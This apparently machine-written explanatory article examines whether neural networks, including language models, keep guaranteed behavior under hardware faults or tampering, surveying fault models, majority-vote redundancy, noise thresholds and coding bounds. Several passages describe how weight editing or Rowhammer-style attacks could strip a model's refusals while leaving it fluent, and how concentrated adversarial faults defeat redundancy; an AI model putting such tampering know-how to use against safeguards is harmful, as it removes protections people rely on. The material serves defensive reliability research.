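# Can neural networks guarantee their behavior when components fail or are tampered with?

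## Faults, tampering and what a guarantee promises

Fault tolerance is the ability of a system to keep behaving in a specified way after some of its parts have failed. Engineers usually achieve it through redundancy, building in more parts than the task needs so that the working parts can outvote or expose the broken ones. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952) gave the subject a mathematical foundation by showing that a computing machine can work reliably even though each of its parts occasionally errs, provided the errors are rare enough and the designer uses enough parts.

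The same question now arises for neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. They run on chips that occasionally miscalculate, and anyone who can write to the memory holding a network can change it. Their behavior comes from training by gradient descent, which automatically adjusts up to billions of numbers to improve the outputs, so usually no engineer has decided where the redundancy should go, or whether there should be any. Some of this behavior matters for safety. For example, developers train language models to refuse requests for help with building a weapon, and that refusal is less useful if it disappears when part of the model breaks or someone deliberately breaks it. Testing whether it would disappear requires specifying exactly what may break and what must survive, both of which are harder to specify for a language model than for an adding machine.

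### Networks of neurons and networks of gates

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. In the notation of El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, neuron j takes the outputs y_i of the neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight w_ji and adds up the products:

s_j = Σ_i w_ji y_i

The neuron then passes the sum s_j through a fixed activation function φ to give its output y_j = φ(s_j). The sum usually also includes a constant called a bias. One common activation function returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network runs.

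*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes step by step the transformer, the layered design that language models use. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes a weighted average of the lists at other positions into each position's list, and a small network of ordinary neurons then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model produces a next token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

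A logic circuit is a loop-free network of gates in which every signal is 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. A NOT gate reverses its single input, and a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

The comparison between neural networks and electrical circuits is older than modern AI. Von Neumann's basic part was a unit that fires when the number of active inputs reaches a threshold. With two inputs, it computes AND if the threshold is two and OR if the threshold is one. He called this unit a neuron but said it "might equally well have been called an electrical relay". In today's terms, its weights all equal 1 and its activation function is a step function.

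Theorems also link circuits to transformers. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision, writing out no intermediate steps, can recognize only what fixed-depth circuits with majority gates can. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that the match is exact for an idealized transformer with enough blank tokens added to its input. But these results concern which functions the two can compute and don't establish what happens when a part fails. One could translate a transformer into a circuit and protect every gate, but the protection would apply to that circuit rather than to the trained network on the chip. Errors also spread differently, because a circuit that rounds each signal to 0 or 1 removes small disturbances at every step, while a network of continuous values may pass them on.

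### Fault models

*Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (Gärtner, 1999) sets out the usual distinction between a fault, an error and a failure. A fault is a defect at the lowest level, such as a memory cell that always returns 0. It may put the system into a wrong state, which is an error, and the error may lead to a failure, which is a departure from what the specification requires. The designer must first specify the faults to tolerate. This specification, called a fault model, defines precisely which components can fail, how many, in what way, and whether by chance or deliberately. The component may be a gate, a neuron, a weight, a stored bit, an internal feature of a language model or a whole model, and a result about one kind of component does not necessarily apply to another.

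In a crash fault, a component stops working and contributes zero. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, simulate a chip that produces crash faults by design. The chip saves energy by running at a voltage too low for perfect arithmetic, and it checks its running sums after every four multiplications. When a check fails, it discards those four products, effectively setting four weights to zero for that calculation. Brains have crash faults too, and Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, assume that a biologically realistic synapse fails about half the time.

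A random bit flip turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. An alpha particle striking a memory chip can cause one. The harm depends heavily on which bit flips. The standard 32-bit format has one sign bit, eight bits for the exponent and 23 for the digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the last digit bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a study of image-recognition networks, therefore concentrates on the sign and exponent bits. It also treats flips in weights separately from flips in neuron outputs, because a corrupted weight stays in memory and affects one input after another, while the next input overwrites a corrupted output. Error-correcting memory repairs single flips but typically not multiple ones. Faults can also begin outside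 memory. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how operators run language models in data centers, transient hardware errors can corrupt the matrix multiplications inside a model without raising any alarm.

Under Gaussian noise, every neuron keeps working, but its output is off by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This noise occurs in analog chips, which compute with continuous physical quantities to save energy, and in the firing of biological neurons. Copying neurons helps less against noise than against crashes. Zlokapa and colleagues point out that repeating a neuron N times only reduces the noise to σ/√N, so a hundred copies reduce it by a factor of ten.

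In a Byzantine fault, a term from distributed computing, a component sends an arbitrary value, possibly the worst one available. A defective circuit that outputs wrong numbers is one example. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that no network tolerates even one Byzantine neuron if the value it sends has no limit, because the output is a weighted sum and a large enough value from the last layer pushes it past any tolerance. They therefore assume a bound C on what a faulty neuron can transmit, reasoning that a biological synapse can carry only so much charge. The bound must be modest to be useful, and the limit of the 32-bit number format, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, is far too large.

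The adversarial model covers tampering, where a person chooses which components to change and their new values, perhaps knowing the whole network. Someone who holds the file of weights can simply edit it, but tampering can also go through the hardware. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrates a Rowhammer attack on a graphics card, in which a program accesses rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring rows. The flips cut the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. Adversarial fault models usually limit how much the attacker can change, because a failure probability doesn't apply to deliberate choices. *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* (2019), for example, allows one altered weight or bias per run and assumes that no faults occur during training.

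Tampering can do more damage per changed weight than random failure, because an attacker chooses which weights to change. If each of a billion weights fails with probability one in a million, about a thousand will be wrong, scattered at random. An attacker who can change only ten weights can look for the ten that do the most damage. Models of random failure also make simplifying assumptions. Von Neumann gave every part the same constant failure probability and conceded that this was unrealistic, since real parts differ from one another, drift with time and may fail more often on some inputs than on others.

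### What has to survive

Even once the fault model is fixed, one could guarantee different things. The strictest guarantee is that the output does not change at all. This is the natural goal for an adding circuit, whose sum is either right or wrong. But it only ensures that the network matches its fault-free original, including the original's defects. If the undamaged language model answers a dangerous question, a perfectly fault-tolerant version answers it too.

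A weaker guarantee limits how far the output moves. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui consider a network that approximates a target function to within ε′ when intact, and require it to stay within a larger tolerance ε after the faults. With ε′ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the faults may add up to 0.04 of error. This kind of guarantee suits a network that outputs a steering angle better than one that generates text. A language model computes a score for every possible next token, and a bound on how far each score moves guarantees that the top-scoring token stays the same only if it leads by more than twice the bound. Otherwise a different token may be chosen, and since each token becomes part of the next input, that one change can alter the rest of the answer.

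A guarantee can also promise that a chosen property still holds, for example that the model refuses a certain class of request, even if its other answers change. Gärtner distinguishes safety properties, which hold if something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which hold if something good eventually happens. For traffic lights at a crossing, safety means that no two ever show green at once, and liveness means that a waiting car eventually gets across. A system can sacrifice liveness to keep safety. The ground control system of the Ariane 5 rocket kept running if one component failed, but its designers had it stop in a safe state if a second failed, because protecting the cargo and the launch site mattered more than launching. Likewise, a language model that shuts down when a check finds corrupted weights gives no answers at all, and therefore no harmful ones. Such a system need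 only detect damage, not repair it. Gärtner argues that detection is easier, although the detector must itself withstand the faults.

Someone has to build a mechanism that shuts down a damaged network, because otherwise the network generally keeps producing tokens. The network also has to compute its refusals, so a fault can disable them. The dangerous fault is one that removes the refusals but leaves the model otherwise fluent.

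In another respect the property is much harder to guarantee, because someone must first define it. Formally, a violation of a safety property must be an identifiable event after which nothing can make the run safe again. Two green lights are such an event, but the equivalent in a conversation is hard to identify. A request can arrive in another language or in innocent-looking pieces, and an answer can refuse in its first sentence and comply in its third. Checking every case is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just twenty tokens. One can replace the property with a substitute, such as the verdict of a second model that grades the answers. A proof would then cover the grader's verdicts, and testing would still be needed to measure how well they track actual harm.

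### Proofs, certificates and tests

A worst-case guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every corruption the fault model allows. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, for example, define a network as robust to a given number of faulty neurons only if its output stays within the allowed error no matter which neurons are faulty. Such a proof covers sabotage as well as accidents, provided the attacker causes only the number and kinds of faults the fault model allows.

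A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that a property fails with at most a stated probability under random faults. Zlokapa and colleagues prove one for specially constructed networks made only of faulty neurons. If the synapse failure rate and the noise σ are both below certain thresholds, such a network can evaluate any logical formula with an arbitrarily small error probability, but a smaller error requires more neurons. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) bound the output error when a small random subset of neurons or weights crashes. Neither result protects against an attacker, because an attacker does not pick components at random.

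A certificate is a guarantee computed from the weights of one particular trained network. For a small network, it may be enough to test every possible faulty value. *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* converts the weights to integers so that there are finitely many such values, then tests all of them for every weight and bias. The result applies to that network on the inputs tested, and a retrained network needs a new calculation.

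Larger networks have too many possible combinations of faults to test them all, so researchers test a sample. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten neurons out of a thousand, not counting the different values they could send or inputs the network could receive. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports tests with 500 configurations of faulty weights, each on 1,000 images, and 100,000 configurations of faulty neuron outputs, each on one image. Samples of this size give a fair picture of average behavior under random faults but are much less informative about rare disasters. If 500 randomly drawn configurations all pass, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.6% of such configurations fail, and an attacker needs to find only one that does.

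McCourt and colleagues trained thousands of language models, with up to about a billion weights, on simulated faulty hardware. Beyond a certain size, larger models lost a smaller share of their capacity to the faults. The researchers conjecture that, below some fault rate, a fixed share of capacity survives however large the model grows. Their tests suggest this, but it has not yet been proved.

### Triple modular redundancy

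A very simple design with a provable benefit gives three identical modules the same input. Each outputs 0 or 1, and a voter passes on the majority value. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analyzed this design for computers in space and military use, where repair during operation is impractical.

Suppose that each module errs with probability p, independently of the others, and that the voter never errs. The result is wrong if exactly two modules err or if all three do. There are three possible pairs, so exactly two err with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three err with probability p³. The total is

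3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.01 this comes to 0.000298, about 34 times lower than the error of a single module. The relative improvement is smaller for less reliable modules. At p = 0.1 the error is 0.028, at p = 0.5 it is still 0.5, and above that voting increases the error. The redundancy factor, which is the number of components in the reliable version divided by the number in the original, is three, not counting the voter.

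The size of the modules therefore matters. Lyons and Vanderkulk consider a computer that must run for as long as its average time to failure. If failures arrive at a constant rate, it finishes without failing with probability 0.37. Triplicating the whole computer lowers that to 0.31. Dividing it into 60 equally reliable modules, triplicating each and voting after each raises the probability to about 0.95. Both designs use the same amount of hardware apart from the voters, but the second is more reliable because it votes while each module is still very likely to be right.

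All of this assumes that the modules fail independently. If each module fails with probability p = 0.01 and a tenth of its failures come from a cause that affects all three at once, the error cannot fall below 0.001, because voting cannot correct these common-cause failures. Three copies of one trained network share every flaw in its weights. Dependence can even make voting less reliable than a single module. If errors always come in pairs, with each pair equally likely, the majority is wrong with probability 0.015 when p = 0.01.

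The calculation also assumes that outputs can be compared. Correct modules in a logic circuit output the same bit, but language models can answer a question correctly in different words, so a voter that looks for identical strings may find no majority among three good answers. Finally, the calculation assumes that the voter can be trusted. If every component can err, so can the voter, and as von Neumann observed, a single output line cannot be more reliable than the last component that produces it.

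## Reliable computation from unreliable gates by majority vote

Because a single voter can fail, von Neumann's design carries every signal on many wires at once and uses many small voters to correct errors at regular intervals. Every logic gate, including the voters, outputs the wrong bit with probability ε, independently of the other gates and of the input, so the guarantees are probabilistic.

### Bundles of wires and restoring stages

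Von Neumann called the technique multiplexing. A bundle of N wires carries each bit. Faults will make some wires disagree, so the designer sets a tolerance Δ. The bundle stands for 1 if at least (1 − Δ)N wires carry a 1, and for 0 if at most ΔN do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. With N = 1,000 and Δ = 0.07, a bundle stands for 1 if at least 930 wires carry a 1.

N copies of each gate in the original circuit then work in parallel. The first copy takes the first wire of every input bundle, the second copy takes the second wire, and so on. A failed gate corrupts only one of the N wires in the output bundle, which is harmless by itself.

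Errors accumulate even when no further gate fails. For example, a majority gate might have three input bundles of five wires each. Two of the bundles should carry 1 but have one wrong wire each, and the third correctly carries 0. Wherever one of the first two bundles has a wrong wire, the majority is 0 instead of 1. If the two wrong wires are at different positions, their errors add up and two of the five output wires are wrong. After a few more steps like this, the bundle no longer represents a value.

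A restoring stage therefore follows each computing step. This layer of votes reduces the accumulated errors before the next step. It splits each of the bundle's N wires into three, shuffles the 3N wires in a fixed pattern and feeds them, three at a time, into N majority gates. If a share α of the original wires is wrong, and the wrong ones are scattered at random, the share of wrong output wires is about 3α² − 2α³. The stage reduces 5% wrong wires to about 0.7%, and 21% to about 12%. Von Neumann compared this to the electronics of his time, in which some vacuum tubes performed logic and others only amplified weakened signals.

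The shuffle is essential because without it, the three copies of a wrong wire would go into the same majority gate, and the vote could not correct the error. Von Neumann did not construct a suitable shuffling pattern, but he thought it plausible that most complicated ones would work.

The majority gates in the restoring stage also fail with probability ε, so each stage adds about εN new wrong wires while removing old ones. Whether the design works depends on which effect is larger.

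### The threshold for majority gates

Suppose that each of the three inputs to a majority gate is wrong with probability a, independently of the others. Most of them are wrong with probability 3a² − 2a³, as in triple modular redundancy. The output is wrong if most inputs are wrong and the gate works, or if most are right and the gate fails:

m(a) = (1 − ε)(3a² − 2a³) + ε(1 − 3a² + 2a³) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3a² − 2a³).

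A long series of restoring stages applies m again and again. An error level can persist only if it is a fixed point, which means that m(a) = a. One fixed point is always a = 1/2. A wire that is right half the time carries no information, and voting can't create any. To find the others, write a = 1/2 − x, so that x is the wire's advantage over a coin toss. Then 3a² − 2a³ becomes 1/2 − 3x/2 + 2x³, and one stage turns the advantage x into

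x′ = (1 − 2ε)(3x/2 − 2x³).

Setting x′ equal to x and dividing by x gives 1 = (1 − 2ε)(3/2 − 2x²), or

x² = 3/4 − 1/(2(1 − 2ε)).

The right-hand side is positive only if 1 − 2ε exceeds 2/3, so ε must be below 1/6. The growth of a very small advantage also shows this. The x³ term is then negligible, so each stage multiplies the advantage by 1.5(1 − 2ε), which is greater than 1 if ε is below 1/6 and less than 1 if ε is above it.

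With ε = 0.01, the formula gives x ≈ 0.4897, so the error settles at about 0.0103. Starting from a = 0.1, the error falls to 0.037, 0.014, 0.0106 and 0.0103 over four stages. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the last gate. With ε = 0.20, the only fixed point is 1/2. Even a bit that starts out correct has an error of 0.20 after one stage, 0.26 after two, 0.30 after three and 0.42 after ten. After fifty stages, the error is within about 0.001 of 1/2, the error of a coin toss.

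The steady error rises continuously to 1/2 as ε increases to 1/6, so gates slightly better than this threshold preserve very little information. At ε = 0.16, some information about a bit remains after any number of stages, but the wire carrying it is wrong 38% of the time.

### From keeping a bit to computing with it

So far, the derivation proves only that majority gates can store a bit. Computing is harder because a computing gate combines signals that represent different things, and a single wrong input may make its output wrong. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2024), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, therefore split von Neumann's method into two requirements. First, the restoring operation must have at least two stable error levels, one for each value of the bit. Second, the computing gates must not push a signal so far from its level that the restoring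 operation moves it to the other one. The first requirement gives a threshold for storing a bit, and the second may give a lower threshold for computing.

Von Neumann first proved a threshold for computing that was much lower than 1/6. His scheme used single wires rather than bundles, and it performed every step of the computation in triplicate, followed by a vote. A three-input gate that computes something new errs with probability at most ε plus the sum of its three input errors. If each signal has an error of at most η, each vote reduces this to m(η), and the next gate raises it to at most ε + 3m(η). The error stays within η if this bound is no larger than η. Such an η exists only when ε is below about 0.0073, and at that limit η is about 0.06. To keep the error to 2%, the gates must fail no more than 0.41% of the time.

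This first scheme proves that errors are controllable, but each additional layer of the original circuit triples the number of gates, so 20 layers take about 3²⁰, or 3.5 billion. Von Neumann remarked that the limit of 0.0073 had "no absolute significance", since voting more than once at each step would raise it, whereas 1/6 was essential to the method. He called the procedure impractical and moved on to bundles. For bundles made entirely of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1, he calculated a limit of 0.0107.

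Hajek and Weller (1991) closed the gap for three-input gates in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*. They proved that 1/6 is the exact threshold for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. They note that repeated rounds of triplication, as von Neumann suggested, reach only 0.0947. To reach 1/6, they put many layers of voting before each computing gate, so that its inputs have almost exactly the steady error from the derivation above. They also replaced the NAND gate with a three-input version that takes one copy of the first signal and two copies of the second. Its output has an error somewhat below 1/2, and more layers of voting bring the error back to the steady level.

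Hajek and Weller's proof that reliable computation is impossible at ε ≥ 1/6 again depends on how well noisy gates preserve a bit. In a formula of three-input gates, at most 3^(L−1) inputs can reach the output through fewer than L gates. If a function depends on more inputs than that, at least one of them has to pass through L or more noisy gates. When all other inputs are fixed so that the answer depends on this one alone, the formula has to preserve a single bit through at least L layers. No three-input gate does this better than a majority gate, and at ε ≥ 1/6 majority gates lose the bit as L grows. Such formulas therefore cannot reliably compute functions of many variables, however many gates they use.

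Most real logic uses gates with two inputs, where a majority vote makes no sense because one against one is a tie. Evans and Pippenger, in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found the threshold for formulas made of two-input NAND gates. Feed a NAND gate two independent copies of a signal that is 1 with probability p. Its output is 1 with probability

p′ = (1 − ε) − (1 − 2ε)p².

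One such layer inverts the signal, and a second layer turns it back. Restoring works if the two layers together have two stable values of p, one high and one low. These exist only if (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε) is greater than 3/4, so ε must be below a threshold of (3 − √7)/4, or about 0.08856. At ε = 0.05, for example, a signal meant as 1 settles at about a 92% chance of being 1, and a signal meant as 0 settles at about a 20% chance of being 1. The error rates, about 8% and 20%, differ because NAND, unlike a majority gate, treats 0 and 1 differently.

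Evans and Pippenger's impossibility proof covered only NAND gates and assumed that the formula's inputs were themselves noisy. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, removed both restrictions and showed that the same noise threshold holds for all sixteen kinds of two-input gate, even with perfect inputs. A noisy gate can strengthen the influence of a given input bit, so the proof cannot simply show that every gate weakens it. For example, at an OR gate with ε = 0.1, the bit can shift the probability of a 0 by 0.10 on each of the two incoming wires and by 0.128 on the output wire. Unger therefore multiplies this shift by a factor that depends on how often the wire is 0 on average. At or above the threshold, no gate can increase the product, and over many layers it shrinks toward zero.

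Gates with more inputs tolerate more noise. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result for three inputs to every odd number k. Their threshold for formulas is 0.233 for five inputs and 0.271 for seven, and it approaches 1/2 as k grows. The practical gain may be smaller, because this comparison assumes the same ε for every k, while a physical gate with more inputs may well fail more often.

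Signals with more than two values can also help. Tan and colleagues give each wire a third value that marks a detected error, which lets two-input gates compute reliably up to ε = 1/6, nearly twice the limit for two-valued signals. In their fault model, a failing gate produces each of the two wrong values equally often, so half of all failures produce or erase the error value rather than exchanging 0 and 1.

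### Formulas and circuits

The exact thresholds all apply to formulas, where two parts that need the same intermediate result must each compute it separately from the original inputs. In a general circuit, one gate can send its output to many others. Real chips share results this way, and so do von Neumann's bundles, since a restoring stage splits each wire into three.

Sharing gate outputs saves gates but makes the analysis much harder. In a formula, the inputs to each gate come from separate sets of gates with no failures in common, so the input errors are independent once the original inputs are fixed. The derivation of m(a) depends on this independence. In a circuit, one failed gate can corrupt several inputs of a later vote.

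Every formula is also a circuit, so circuits tolerate at least as much noise as formulas. The best proven upper limit on the noise circuits can tolerate is weaker than the limit for formulas. Pippenger proved in 1988 that formulas of k-input gates fail once ε reaches 1/2 − 1/(2k), and Feder extended this to circuits. Evans and Schulman then lowered the limit for circuits to 1/2 − 1/(2√k).

They derive the limit by bounding how much information about an input can reach the output. A gate that flips its output with probability ε passes on at most a share (1 − 2ε)² of the information it receives. With k inputs per gate, at most k^d paths connect the output to an input d layers away, so the output contains at most (k(1 − 2ε)²)^d of the information about that input. When k(1 − 2ε)² is less than 1, this share approaches zero as d grows. The bound may overestimate the information that reaches the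 output, because it adds up the information on all paths as if none of it overlapped.

| Type of network | Reliable computation possible | Proved impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, two-input gates | ε below 0.0886 | ε of 0.0886 or more |
| Circuit, two-input gates | ε below 0.0886 | ε of 0.146 or more |
| Formula, three-input gates | ε below 0.167 | ε of 0.167 or more |
| Circuit, three-input gates | ε below 0.167 | ε of 0.211 or more |

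Unger conjectured that the threshold for two-input formulas also holds for circuits, and later wrote that the bounds for circuits are worse only because circuits are harder to analyze. The conjecture appears to be still open in 2026. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) generalizes the information argument to gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 at different rates, but for equal rates it gives the same limit as Evans and Schulman. *Doeblin Curves* (2026) proves bounds for circuits whose signals take more than two values, but these are also limits on what noisy circuits can do, not an exact threshold. The gap hardly matters to designers, because nobody would want to build a machine from gates that fail one time in ten, but it matters more for theory because it leaves open whether sharing intermediate results can ever make a computation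 more tolerant of noise.

### The last gate and the exact failure rate

A single output wire can be no more reliable than the last gate, so redundancy cannot bring the error of the final bit below 1% when ε = 0.01. The theorems therefore use a modest definition of reliable. Evans and Schulman's version requires only that noisy circuits can achieve the same fixed error level, below 1/2, for every function. A formula of gates with ε = 0.16 meets this definition even though its answer may be wrong 38% of the time.

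Bundles only partly avoid the floor. The probability that more than 7% of the wires in the output bundle are wrong can be made as small as one likes, but the component that turns those N wires into one answer has to be more reliable than the gates in the machine. In practice that may be acceptable, because one very reliable part is cheaper than a million of them.

Another weakness of the exact thresholds is that the constructions of Hajek and Weller and of Evans and Pippenger assume that every gate fails with probability exactly ε and that the designer knows ε. Unger (2010), in *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible*, proved that making some gates perfect can make formulas of two-input gates less reliable. For some rate α below the threshold of 0.08856, such formulas can compute every function if all gates fail at rate α, but almost no function if an adversary may set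 each gate's failure rate to either 0 or α.

The reason is that these formulas use the noise. Consider NOR gates, which output 1 only when both inputs are 0. Near the threshold, a NOR gate preserves the most information when its inputs are 0 about 61% of the time, and noise of the expected strength helps keep the signals near that level. Without noise, two inputs that are 0 with probability p produce an output that is 0 with probability 1 − p². Starting from 0.608, successive layers give 0.631, 0.602, 0.638 and 0.594. The swings keep growing until the signals alternate between almost always 0 and almost never 0, whatever the input was. An adversary can therefore erase the information by removing the noise from a block of gates.

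Unger does not know how small α can be, so it is unclear what the result means in practice. A manufacturer could test gates and group those with similar failure rates, but a chip factory prints all the gates at once and can't sort them afterward. Cruder designs avoid this problem because their proofs use only an upper limit on the failure rate. For two-input NAND gates, Evans and Pippenger adapt von Neumann's argument to show that any rates up to 0.0119 are acceptable. For three-input gates, Hajek and Weller cite a proof by Pippenger that works up to 0.08415. These lower limits are the ones to use for real hardware, where nobody knows each gate's exact failure rate, though they still require that gates fail independently.

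### The price in gates

Thresholds determine whether reliable computation is possible, but not how many gates it requires. In von Neumann's scheme, that number depends on how many wires are in each bundle. For NAND gates that fail with probability 0.005, he estimated the probability that a computing step followed by its restoring stage would leave a bundle outside its tolerance of 7%. His formula gives about 3% for 1,000 wires, 6 in a million for 5,000 wires, 3 in ten billion for 10,000 wires and 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ for 20,000 wires.

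Von Neumann applied this to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each of which operates once every five microseconds. Together the tubes operate 1.4 × 10¹³ times in eight hours. To make only about one error in that time, the machine needs bundles of roughly 14,000 wires. If each tube acts as one NAND gate, about 42,000 gates replace each original one, because a computing step takes N gates and the restoring stage, which needs two layers of NAND gates, takes another 2N. He also did the calculation for the brain, assuming 10¹³ basic parts that each operate ten times a second and one serious error in 10,000 years, and got bundles of 28,000.

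Such factors make the design impractical for almost any purpose, but they grow very slowly with the size of the task. Because the probability of a malfunction falls exponentially with N, a moderately wider bundle is enough for a far larger computation. Von Neumann estimated that in the vacuum-tube example, 25% more wires would make errors 1,600 times rarer. If a circuit has V gates, each bundle must malfunction with a probability well below 1/V, so N must be proportional to log V. The reliable circuit then has on the order of V log V gates. Dobrushin and Ortyukov made this part of von Neumann's argument rigorous in 1977.

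Redundancy also slows computation, since signals have to pass through the restoring stages. Theory gives only loose bounds on this delay. For three-input gates with ε = 0.001, Hajek and Weller report that it is enough for about 31% of the layers to do nothing but correct errors, while the best proof shows only that 0.2% are necessary.

The logarithm in the number of gates is unavoidable for some functions. The clearest example is parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the input bits are 1, so changing any single bit changes the answer. The sensitivity of a function is the largest number of bits, over all inputs, that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Parity of n bits has sensitivity n. So does the AND of n bits, because when all of them are 1, flipping any one changes the answer from 1 to 0.

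Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, prove that a noisy circuit for the parity of n bits needs at least on the order of n log n gates. The first step of the proof, which they take from Dobrushin and Ortyukov, moves part of the noise from the gates to the wires. A gate that fails with probability ε behaves exactly like a somewhat more reliable gate whose input wires each flip their bit with a small probability δ. If m wires carry an input bit into the circuit, all of them flip with probability δ^m, and then nothing later in the circuit can recover the bit, even though it was correct at the start.

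Parity depends on every bit, so the circuit has to receive all n of them correctly, unless an even number of errors cancel out. Suppose each input wire is wrong with probability δ = 0.01 and everything after the input wires is perfect. With one wire per bit, the circuit's output for the parity of 1,000 bits is indistinguishable from a coin toss. Taking a majority vote among five wires per bit reduces the probability of error to about 1%. For a million bits, five wires per bit again give a coin toss, and nine are needed to bring the error back to about 1%. The number of wires per bit grows with the logarithm of n, and since each gate has a limited number of inputs, the number of gates per bit must too.

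Dobrushin and Ortyukov stated a more general version of the theorem in 1977, in which any function of sensitivity s needs on the order of s log s gates. Pippenger and his coauthors found two questionable steps in the proof, saw no obvious way to repair them, and proved the case of parity differently. Gács and Gál then proved the general version in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates* (1994). *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees* also credits Reischuk and Schmeltz, and notes that the general version matters because it covers the AND and the OR of n bits, which the proof for parity does not.

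The logarithmic redundancy factor is a worst case, however. Pippenger and colleagues note that an earlier theorem of Pippenger's shows that a broad class of functions needs only a constant factor. This is consistent with the lower bound, which never exceeds the order of n log n gates because the sensitivity of a function of n bits is at most n. Without noise, parity needs only about n gates, so the bound implies a logarithmic factor for it, but it implies no redundancy for a function that already needs n² gates.

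### Why denser codes do not remove the cost

A bundle stores one bit in N places, which makes it a repetition code, the simplest kind of error-correcting code. Communication engineers long ago replaced repetition with codes that encode many message bits together in one block. If n stored bits hold k message bits, the ratio k/n is the rate of the code. Its distance d is the smallest number of places in which two valid blocks differ, and a block can be recovered if fewer than d of its bits are missing. With repetition, k times d equals n, so doubling the distance halves the rate. In the best codes for storage, k and d both grow in proportion to n. A computer built on such a code might need only a constant redundancy factor.

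The lower bound for parity does not exclude this, because its proof assumes that the inputs arrive as single bits, which the circuit has to copy many times. The proof does not apply if the data arrives already encoded. The difficulty is then to compute on the data without decoding it first, since decoding would expose it to faults.

Krishna and Zémor (2025), in *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits*, prove that efficient codes resist exactly this. They consider a very simple operation, the CNOT gate, which flips one message bit if another message bit is 1. A useful code should allow it on chosen message bits inside a block, and to keep the overhead constant the small circuit that performs it must have a fixed depth, however long the block is. They show that any family of linear codes (those whose valid blocks are closed under bitwise addition) with this ability satisfies

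k = O(n / d^(1/q)),

where q is a constant that depends on the depth of the small circuit. If d grows, the rate k/n must go to zero. A code can therefore have a constant rate, a growing distance or short circuits for CNOT gates on encoded data, but not all three.

The proof relies on the fact that, in a fixed-depth circuit of two-input gates, each output can depend on only a fixed number of stored bits. When the controlling message bit is 1, the CNOT operation must change at least d stored bits, because the result must be another valid block. Each of those changes depends on the controlling bit, so that bit must be readable from a small set of stored bits. It must also be readable from many separate small sets, on the order of d of them, because otherwise an adversary could erase a few bits that the sets have in common and ruin the operation. Coding theorists already knew that codes with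 so many small, separate sets for reading each message bit have a poor rate.

How much this rules out depends on q. With q = 4, and leaving constants aside, making the distance 10,000 times larger lowers the rate by a factor of at least ten. With a repetition code, the rate would fall by a factor of 10,000. The theorem therefore allows codes that are much better than bundles, as long as the redundancy factor still grows with the protection. Deeper circuits can avoid this limit. Krishna and Zémor cite a construction by Spielman that computes on data in an efficient code and increases both the number of bits and the number of time steps by a factor that is a power of a logarithm.

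Their model assumes that gates never fail, that error correction between operations adds no overhead, and that nobody has to encode the input or decode the output. These assumptions make the designer's task easier, which strengthens the impossibility result. But the model's faults are erasures placed by an adversary, whereas von Neumann's gates fail at random. The theorem also covers only designs that replace each gate of the original circuit, one after another, with a small circuit acting on a single block. Krishna and Zémor therefore describe it as evidence, not proof, that keeping the redundancy factor constant reduces tolerance to many errors.

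## Faults chosen by an adversary

The noise thresholds for majority voting apply to gates that fail by chance, so they give no guarantee against tampering. Random failures at a rate of 1% are scattered over the whole machine, but an adversary who can corrupt 1% of the gates can choose gates that are all in one place.

Von Neumann's vacuum-tube computer has 42,000 gates in place of each of its 2,500 tubes, or 105 million in total. Only 14,000 gates drive the wires of any one bundle, so an opponent who controls 0.013% of the machine's gates can reverse every wire in that bundle. The restoring stages that follow will then preserve the wrong value. Random faults, by contrast, would make even 7% of a bundle's wires wrong only about once in eight hours.

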